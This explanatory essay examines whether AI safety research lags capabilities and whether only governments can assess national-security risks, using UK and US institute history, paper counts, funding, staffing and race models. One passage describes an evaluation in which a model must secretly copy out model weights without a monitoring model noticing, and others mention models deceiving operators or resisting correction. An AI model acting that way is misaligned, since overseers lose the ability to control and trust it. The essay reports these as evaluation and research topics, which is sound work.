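# Whether AI safety research lags behind AI capabilities, and whether only governments can assess the national security risks

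## The two claims and the argument they form

In the autumn of 2023 the British government set up a public body to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by its own account the first state body of its kind. Ministers gave two main reasons. The first was that people were getting better at building powerful AI systems faster than at making them safe. The second was that only a government can judge dangers to national security. The two claims need different evidence, and both are vaguer than they first appear.

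### The speech and the policy paper

Rishi Sunak (2023) made the case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. His government had published an analysis of AI risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could be used for terrorism, cyber attacks and fraud. The least likely and most extreme danger he named was humanity losing control of AI completely.

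He then said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He argued that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that they had incentives to compete to build the best models quickest. The country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", he said, not least because "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He added that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. He did not want to rush into regulating something that nobody yet fully understood, and proposed instead to build expertise inside government, in a new AI Safety Institute. According to a UK government press release, he repeated his argument against developers marking their own homework when the summit closed on 2 November.

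Sunak talked about the speed of AI development, but he never claimed that safety was falling behind. That claim came in November, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023, CP 960), a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper presented to Parliament. After listing risks from disinformation to loss of control, the department wrote that at present "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". It said the first step was to better understand the capabilities and risks of these systems. The claim may well be right, but the paper that made it famous presented it as the department's judgement, with no figure or source.

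In the same paper, the department wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because this work requires "very sensitive knowledge".

Two government institutes appear throughout the later history of these claims. The British one opened on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that spring. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, in the UK government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

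The American institute has had three names. The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced it during the Bletchley summit as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By 12 October 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The new name fits President Trump's order that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

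### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) used much the same definition in the weeks before the summit, and noted that such models were then mostly very large transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but CP 960 let the new institute examine a narrow system if its potential for harm was high.

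The definition is relative, so the models covered by the lag claim change over time. A leading model of 2023 is no longer a frontier model in 2026. If researchers have since learned to make the 2023 model safe, that is progress, but it does not settle whether safety is lagging, because the claim now concerns more capable models.

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for instance by training larger models with more computing power or by finding better training methods. Safety research aims to understand, prevent or limit harm from AI systems, including deliberate misuse and loss of control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety very broadly, to cover deliberate or accidental harm to anyone from one person to the whole world, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Under that definition, a study of biased hiring software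 and a study of whether a model would deceive the people supervising it both count as safety research. Anyone counting safety research first has to decide whether to include both.

Safety research and capability research differ partly in purpose, which is harder to observe than method. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, for example, describes using extra training to push AI agents towards the best possible performance at cyber tasks, so that the institute's tests show the most an attacker could get out of a model. At a company that sells coding tools, very similar work would count as capability research.

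A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. By the time it published its agenda, the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber attack skills alone. They cover tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence on a target and developing malware, and the hardest require roughly the skill of a human expert. Because automated tests often miss what a determined user could get from a model, the institute also has cyber and AI specialists probe models by hand. Another set of 50 tasks tests whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, while doing a legitimate job and without a second model noticing. The institute also planned experiments in which some unskilled people attempt cyber tasks with an AI model and others use only the internet.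 The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's performance over what they could do with other tools.

A national security risk assessment is a judgement about what a model can do, who might use it, what is vulnerable and how bad the result would be. These tests cover only the first part. For example, a model that can break into a certain kind of industrial control system is a grave danger if many of those systems are exposed and hostile groups want to attack them, and a small danger if neither is true, but its test result is the same either way.

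Sunak spoke of assessing risks, while the department spoke of running evaluations, a claim that is much harder to defend. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* tasks CAISSI with leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, meaning evaluations that do not use information legally restricted to people with security clearance. CAISSI is itself part of a government, so its work does not show that outsiders can do the same. But the British department's reason, the need for very sensitive knowledge, applies weakly at best to a test that requires no clearance. Other tests may require it, since NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release, also provides for testing in classified environments.

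### The argument, premise by premise

Neither the speech nor the policy paper sets the reasoning out in full. Put together, they yield this argument:

1. The ability to build powerful AI systems is outpacing the ability to make them safe.
2. Developers have incentives to build the best models quickly, and this helps explain why safety lags.
3. The public cannot rely on developers' own safety tests alone.
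4. Some assessments, those of risks to national security, need knowledge that only states hold.
5. So the state must carry out assessments itself.

The lag claim in premise 1 has at least two meanings. It can mean an input lag, in which safety research receives less money, staff or computing power than capability research, or its share grows too slowly. It can also mean a result lag, in which methods for making systems safe fall further behind what the systems can do, regardless of spending. Either can occur without the other, since safety methods could keep up on a small budget or fall behind on a large one. The word "outpaces" points to the result lag, since it compares how fast two abilities grow. The nearest thing to evidence in CP 960 is a remark in a box on evaluation priorities, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that current safeguards could not stop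 determined people from misusing AI systems. That describes a shortfall at one moment, and the department would have needed at least two measurements to show that it was growing.

Premise 2 is partly a reconstruction. Sunak mentioned the incentive to build quickly as a reason to distrust developers' tests (premise 3), not as a cause of any lag, but it can plausibly be both. A company in a hurry may put too little into safety research, and it may also be too lenient in testing a model it badly wants to release. Economists would call the first a market failure, because the developer gains from speed while other people bear part of the risk. But the lag could have a different cause. Making AI systems safe might simply be a harder scientific problem than making them powerful, in which case a developer with no commercial pressure would face the same gap.

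The policy paper gives more support for Premise 3 than the speech did. Besides the conflict of interest, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology pointed out that developers' safety work followed no common standard of quality, and that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. These are good reasons to want an independent assessment, but they do not show that the state has to provide it, since a university or a private auditor with access to the models would also lack the developer's interest in a quick release. An auditor paid by the developer might share some of that interest, but that is an argument about how to fund auditors.

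Premise 4 is therefore the one that singles out the state, and its key word is "only". The department wrote of very sensitive knowledge, but the state is not always the only holder of such knowledge. A private virology laboratory, for example, may know things that would be reckless to publish. The AI Security Institute withholds some of its methods because they are sensitive, and its published agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science (science with both beneficial and harmful uses). Such secrecy shows that the work is dangerous to share, but for "only" to be true, some of what an assessor needs must also be unavailable to everyone outside government, such as intelligence about what a hostile group is trying to build or a list of unrepaired weaknesses in military networks.

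### Why the lag and the state's knowledge are separate questions

Premises 1 and 4 are independent of each other, in the logician's sense that either could be true while the other is false.

Suppose first that safety research lags badly but governments have no special knowledge, so everything an evaluator needs to judge a model is in the scientific literature or known to biologists and security researchers outside government. Developers would still be releasing systems they did not know how to make safe. That would be a strong reason to fund more safety research, slow down, or require outside testing, but it would be no reason to prefer a government agency to any other competent, independent tester.

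Even if safety methods kept pace with capabilities and every new model had adequate safeguards, a government might still want to know whether a foreign model, or a stolen one with its safeguards removed, would help a particular group finish a particular weapon. The answer could depend on secret intelligence about that group. If so, Premise 4 would be true even though safety research did not lag.

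So evidence for one premise is not evidence for the other. Figures showing that companies spend little on safety don't show whether an assessment needs state secrets, and a flawless classified assessment of one model wouldn't show whether safety methods in general are falling behind. The premises may also apply to different risks. Premise 4 is most plausible for weapons and cyber attacks, where the adversary's plans and the target's weaknesses matter. It is least plausible for loss of control, which is also on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's list of things for the institute to evaluate. Whether a model deceives its operators or resists correction depends on the model itself, so an outside researcher with good access to it can study this without intelligence reports.

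Premise 5 does not follow from the earlier premises alone. Even if only governments can do something, it doesn't follow that they must, unless it is worth doing and they can do it well. The policy paper also shows that the institute's research depended on access to frontier models, which the leading companies owned and had voluntarily pledged to provide. If only states know the threats and only companies hold the models, neither can make a full assessment without the other, so it is misleading to say that only governments can do it.

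Other arguments could also support the conclusion. Sunak appealed to the legitimacy of nation states as well as their knowledge, and legitimacy has more to do with who may act on a finding than with who can reach it. The department argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it, which is a reason for a state to do its own testing even where a private laboratory could do it equally well. It also wanted evaluators who answer to the public. A reader who rejects premise 4 entirely could accept these arguments and support a government institute while denying that only governments can do its work.

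Premise 4 never covered everything the institute was set up to do. In 2023 its planned evaluations included bias, privacy and the psychological effects of AI, subjects on which an intelligence service has no obvious advantage over a university department. The premise became a better fit in 2025, when the UK government renamed the institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community.

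## How much goes into safety research compared with capabilities

Of the two kinds of lag, the input lag looks easier to check, because money, staff and research papers can be counted, and several people have counted them. But the counts are less complete for work on frontier models, which is central to the question, because much of it happens inside companies that publish little about how they divide their resources. The term "input lag" also covers three different situations, which people often confuse.

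### Three ways to fall behind

Safety research might receive a small share of all spending. Its share might be growing too slowly, or shrinking. Or the absolute gap between the safety and capabilities budgets might be widening.

Safety spending can grow faster than capability spending while the gap between them in dollars widens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annual safety spending rises from $0.2bn to $0.4bn while capability spending rises from $50bn to $75bn. Capability research gets 250 times as much as safety research at the start and about 188 times as much at the end. But the gap grows from $49.8bn to $74.6bn, and safety still gets only about half a percent of the total.

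The widening gap is the least informative of the three. The ratio improves whenever safety spending grows by a larger percentage than capability spending, but the gap narrows only if safety spending grows by more dollars. In the example, capability spending rose by $25bn, so safety spending would have had to rise from $0.2bn to more than $25.2bn, a 126-fold increase, for the gap to narrow. When one budget is hundreds of times larger than the other, the gap will widen under almost any realistic change in priorities.

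A low share is more informative, but only if the reader has some idea of how much is enough. Half a percent might be ample or 30% too little, depending on how many problems are open and how hard and expensive they are to solve. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offered no such benchmark in 2023, and spending figures alone can't provide one. Of the three, a trend in the share is closest to the department's word "outpaces". But detecting a trend requires repeated measurements by the same method, and few of the available figures were produced that way.

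### Research papers

The best series that does meet it covers academic publishing. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety in a fairly narrow sense (frontier systems and misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class, then sorted them into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper.

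| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so the counts for that year will rise. The share should not change much, because the three conferences have similar shares.

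Safety research's share of papers has been growing for years, and it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after the British government made its claim. But other papers outnumbered safety papers by 9,981 in 2026, even with one conference missing, up from 2,683 in 2019.

The compilers acknowledge that the boundary of the safety class is fuzzy. Its largest subfield, with 657 papers, is interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model. Work on explaining a model's outputs to users belongs to a different class, and the classifier has to tell the two apart from the abstract alone. The next largest subfield, with 457 papers, is alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as people intend. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method began as safety research but is now a standard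 step in making commercial chatbots, so a strict reader might exclude many of those papers. The upward trend would remain. Even if all 457 had appeared in 2026 and were excluded, the share for that year would still be 4.5%, three times its 2023 level.

A more serious problem is that papers are a poor guide to effort, because companies publish some kinds of work and keep others secret. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution. Readers soon pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. One also objected that the leading companies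 are often willing to publish safety work but rarely publish research that would improve their best models. If so, safety's share of published work is probably higher than its share of researchers' time.

The same secrecy affects the conference figures, but it's unlikely to explain the rise in safety's share. Including unpublished capability work would bring the 2026 share back down to its 2023 level only if that work amounted to more than 50,000 extra papers, and the conferences accepted about 12,000.

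The share of AI research that counts as safety research depends a good deal on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, includes anything focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal side effects in real-world conditions, which covers a lot of ordinary reliability work. On this definition, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide, 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese papers. The conference classification gives 0.7% or less for each year from 2019 to 2021. The two counts use different pools of papers as well as different definitions, so the apparent fourfold rise from the observatory's 2% to the 8.3% for 2026 would mostly reflect the change of method.

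The totals also don't show which problems researchers work on. Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and only three concern biological risk, although the British government wanted a testing body because of these subjects. Some research on them may be unpublished because it is too sensitive.

### Grants from donors and governments

Philanthropic funders gave about $550m to AI safety in 2025, according to estimates based partly on guesswork from public information. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave about $400m of that. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60m.

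Philanthropic funding is expected to reach about $1.8bn in 2026, more than triple the previous year's total. Nearly all of the increase comes from three funders: Coefficient Giving at about $1bn, Longview at $350m, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250m after giving nothing in this field the year before. These forecasts are rough. The Longview figure, for instance, is double what the organisation moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives to another that passes it on.

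Much of this money does not fund research on how to make models safe. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, allocated about $34m in 2025, of which about $29m went to AI, including policy work as well as science. The pattern is similar for individually recorded grants made between 2005 and mid-2026, which total about $764m. The largest category, at $326m, is building up the field through fellowships, funds that regrant money and large government programmes.

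Governments have also become substantial funders. The recorded grants include about $74m from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5m from Canada, $20m from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7m from Australia, as well as $159m for the UK AI Security Institute. In these records, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that comparison looks unreliable because the records probably miss far more private money than public money. They leave out totals that donors did not break down, and they contain only about $335m from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

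Grants are also a poor measure of total spending on safety research outside companies. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 in the conference classification whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. The compilers treat this as a lower bound, since their search could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix. But it suggests that most of the growth has come from researchers whose salaries don't appear in any tally of safety grants, many of them presumably in ordinary university departments.

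### Safety staff

One advantage of counting people is that the count can include company researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2025, and another 500 did non-technical work such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the technical workforce doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year, and the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

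The author made these estimates by listing organisations and judging the size of their teams. For large companies, the author based this judgement partly on their research agendas and published work. This method can count a dedicated interpretability team but misses engineers who spend some of their time on safety, and the author acknowledged there could be many of them.

A count from March 2026 gives a more direct measure of safety staffing inside the companies. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It did the search for Olson's (2026) Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The firm found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies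 care about safety as much as they claim to?* Anthropic had 119 of them.

The method has errors in both directions. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, including people with vague job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It also counted security staff and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. But it could find only people whose work left a public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low but declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work mainly on reducing risks.

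These companies have an interest in looking safe, but Anthropic's point is fair. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon may work on the same team as people who train it to write better code.

The 11,000 employees also can't all be counted as capability researchers, since they include lawyers, recruiters and a growing number of salespeople. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks industry trends, found that sales and related roles had grown over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a third of the 11,000 worked on capabilities, there would be about ten capability researchers for each safety worker. That imbalance would still be large, but much smaller than you might infer from the 3.4%.

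### Why the popular ratios mislead

Public arguments about AI often cite a single ratio of capability spending to safety spending. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, for example, puts it at between 200:1 and 1,200:1, depending on how you count. Different ways of counting can easily produce a range that wide, or wider, even when every figure is accurate.

The largest figures on the capability side come from data centres and investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725bn for 2026, up 77% from $410bn in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9bn in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Dividing such figures by the grants, and doing the same with staff and papers, gives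 a spread of answers:

| On the capability side | On the safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capital expenditure, 2025: $410bn | Philanthropic grants, 2025: $0.55bn | about 750:1 |
| US private investment in AI, 2025: $285.9bn | Philanthropic grants, 2025: $0.55bn | about 520:1 |
| Four firms' planned capital expenditure, 2026: $725bn | Expected philanthropic grants, 2026: $1.8bn | about 400:1 |
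| Other staff at four AI companies, 2026: about 10,600 | Safety staff found by Glass.ai: 373 | about 28:1 |
| Other papers at ICLR and ICML, 2026: 10,980 | Safety papers: 999 | about 11:1 |

None of these is the ratio of capability research to safety research. Capital expenditure buys buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and much of what the four firms build serves customers. Their data centres run search engines, online shops and other companies' software as well as AI models. Even at a company that sells only AI, a large part of the computing bill goes on answering customers' requests. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took $16.3bn in revenue, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). That spending covers both developing Claude, the company's AI model,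 and running it for paying customers.

Figures for philanthropic safety grants exclude government money, university salaries and what companies spend on their own safety teams. They include policy campaigns and training courses, which aren't research, but these are small compared with the likely omissions. Data centres also host safety experiments, so some safety spending is counted as capabilities spending.

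Most of these errors make capability research look bigger than it is and safety research look smaller, so a ratio of several hundred to one between data-centre spending and grants almost certainly exaggerates the imbalance in research. The true ratio could still be high, because capital expenditure leaves out the pay of researchers, whom AI companies compete fiercely to hire, and the staff and paper ratios don't measure how much computing power each group can use.

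These figures don't show a clear trend either. Between 2025 and 2026, the ratio of capital expenditure to grants falls from about 750:1 to 400:1, but the gap between them widens by more than $300bn, the same pattern as in the invented example. The falling ratio is weak evidence that the balance within research has improved, because it depends on funders meeting their forecasts, and neither capital expenditure nor grants are a measure of research.

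### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

The biggest missing figure may well be how much computing power goes to safety research. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65bn, including $7.33bn for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). If each of the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found there were paid $1m a year, their pay would total $119m, a little under 1% of those expenses. If they also used 5% of the computing budget, that would add about $367m, roughly three times their pay. Both assumptions are invented, but the example shows that a headcount can miss most of the cost of safety research.

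In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It announced a team to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, another researcher, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If it later had ten times as much, it could keep the promise by devoting 2% of the new total to the problem. The company also didn't explain how it would spread the 20% over the four years. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year,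 or very little until the final year.

Kahn reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller allowance in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team published one set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned that month, he complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. By August, nearly half the company's staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had left, according to Fortune (2024). A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, put the team's share of computing power at 1%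 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but later in 2024 it told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, over several years, and that it was still keeping that commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since it mentions many teams. But in it OpenAI promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent systems, a much narrower purpose than AI safety in general. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count work on making its current products refuse harmful requests.

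The reports about the Superalignment team are consistent with one another and with Leike's public statement, so it's reasonable to believe the team got far less computing power than people had understood it would. It's unclear whether OpenAI has broken its literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the company has never said which projects count or how much computing power they have used.

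Nobody outside the leading developers can say what share of their computing power goes to safety research, how much money they spend on it, or whether either has risen since 2023. Without those figures, the worldwide ratio is unknown too. Developers could publish them, for instance by reporting how much computing power they used each year for developing new models, serving customers and safety research. They would also have to publish the rule they used to classify work that makes a model both safer and more useful, because otherwise a company could double its reported safety share just by relabelling projects.

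## Why developers may spend too little on safety

Developers spend too little on safety only if they turn down safety work that would be worth its cost to everyone it affects, so a small safety budget does not by itself show underspending. Economic theory offers three reasons a developer might turn down such work: other people bear much of the harm, rivals benefit from findings they did not pay for, and careful work takes time that a competitor can use to get ahead. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI, which did not represent official policy, also raised the problem of insufficient incentives to invest in reducing risk.

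### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a safety measure, such as a longer round of testing before release, costs $10m and cuts the chance of a $10bn harm by half a percentage point. It prevents an expected $50m of harm, so society is $40m better off. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its own business, it gains only $5m from the measure and does not buy it. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality. The developer would have to bear more than 20% of the harm for the measure to pay for itself. These figures are invented, but any developer that bears only part of the harm will skip measures that cost more than it gains and less than society gains.

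*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives examples of people other than the buyer whom AI could harm. Courts buy software to assess defendants before trial, but if it is biased, it harms the defendants. The harm from declining trust in online sources is spread so widely that nobody could hold one company responsible for it. Future generations can't sue a developer or switch to a competitor. A company also can't lose more than it has, so a developer worth $100bn would bear at most 1% of the cost of a $10tn disaster, even if a court held it fully liable.

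However, developers have a commercial reason to spend on safety, because customers pay for reliable models. A bank won't buy a coding agent that might delete its records. If the $10m measure also made the model reliable enough to bring in another $6m of profit, the developer would gain $11m in total and would buy it. Liability and reputation strengthen the incentive, since each extra percentage point of the harm that the developer bears adds $0.5m to its gain from the measure. Much safety work also improves the product, as training on people's ratings did for chatbots.

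Because of this externality, we should expect developers to neglect the work that mainly protects people who aren't customers, rather than safety in general. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction: market forces add to the discipline of liability when a product harms its buyer, but provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in finding gaps insurance might fill, but the distinction is standard economics. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone design a pathogen is an extreme case, because it may frustrate a paying customer to protect people who will mostly never know it exists.

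Even customers who care about safety may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues compare this with aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. Customers can learn from failures after release, but that works badly if the first serious failure is irreversible. Developers may also misjudge the danger. If the developer in the example believed the measure would cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, it would reject the measure even if it bore all the harm itself.

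A calculation that counted everyone's losses could justify far more spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American policymakers typically place on preventing one death, about $10m. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per head. If the risk fell within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be worthwhile. By comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

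Those sums are the value of removing the risk completely, which no known programme would do, so Jones also models how much risk each dollar would remove. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile under most of the assumptions he tries, even when he gives no weight to people not yet born. In the United States that would be roughly $300bn, compared with the $1.8bn that philanthropic funders may give worldwide in 2026. This is a benchmark of the kind the spending figures lacked, but it depends heavily on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending, and nobody knows either well. It is also an estimate for society as a whole, so a company might ignore it and still serve its shareholders well.

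### Findings that rivals can use

Safety research can also produce benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Suppose a better method for detecting deception in models costs $10m to develop and would save each of three competing developers $6m in expected losses. The research is worth doing, because it would save them $18m in total. But if the method becomes public, whoever pays for it loses $4m and the other two gain $6m each, so each prefers to wait for another to pay. Trout lists these spillovers and the large fixed costs of safety research among the reasons to expect frontier developers to do too little of it.

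A developer that finds a safety method could keep it secret to gain an advantage over its rivals. The prospect of that advantage would strengthen its incentive to do the research, but secrecy would leave rivals' models less safe, and a catastrophe caused by one of them could hurt the developer too. Safety findings are therefore unusual because a developer has some reason to want its competitors to copy them.

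Rivals can copy both safety findings and ideas for making models more capable, so spillovers weaken the incentive to do either kind of research. They can explain why safety's share of research is low only if safety findings spread to rivals more than capability findings do. Safety findings probably do spread more, since companies publish much of their safety work and keep their best capability research to themselves. But publishing is partly the companies' own choice, so they must expect something in return, perhaps in recruitment or reputation.

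AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. Trout describes how an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would harm every developer, however careful. Each developer therefore has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, but also a reason to let others pay for that help. In other fields, governments and charities often fund research that everyone can use, and they could do the same for AI safety whether or not the state also tested models itself.

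### Losing the lead

The race mechanism can affect even a developer that bears most of the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the first example would bear 30% of the harm. It would gain $15m from the $10m measure, so it would buy it. But if the measure delays release by three months, and the developer expects to lose $8m of profit because a rival releases first, the total cost rises to $18m and it declines. If the rival agreed to wait three months too, the developer would avoid the $8m loss and both could afford the measure.

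The best-known formal model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

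A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the model, how much safety teams choose depends on what they know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while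 five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, both choose full safety and the risk falls to zero.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a tiny lead chooses almost no safety, because if it chose more, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

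Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. Their formulas support this when teams go from knowing nothing about capabilities to knowing something. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk rises from zero to about 56% when each team learns its own capability, but it falls to about 42% when every team's capability is public.

The model simplifies a good deal. Each team decides only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival's restraint, and the competition ends as soon as one team finishes. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. That is wrong for safety work that makes an AI system more useful, but Askell and colleagues point out that the argument requires only that safety work add less speed than the other things a developer could buy with the money.

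*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people make more unsafe choices when they fall behind in a race. Unsafe choices were also linked to the opponent's behaviour and the first round. Players bore the risk themselves, so the experiment separates the pressure to keep up from the temptation to put others at risk. But the races were short and stylised, and the findings came from analyses that the researchers had not specified in advance.

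### Whether a shared danger restrains a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a catastrophe would not be enough to slow developers down, even if the catastrophe would ruin them all. In his model, two players decide when to deploy a system that might cause a disaster affecting both, and the loser of the race gets almost nothing. The harm from the disaster lowers a player's payoff equally whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to do so, so even an enormous potential disaster does not make waiting more attractive. Tan finds that a larger disaster widens the range of conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss.

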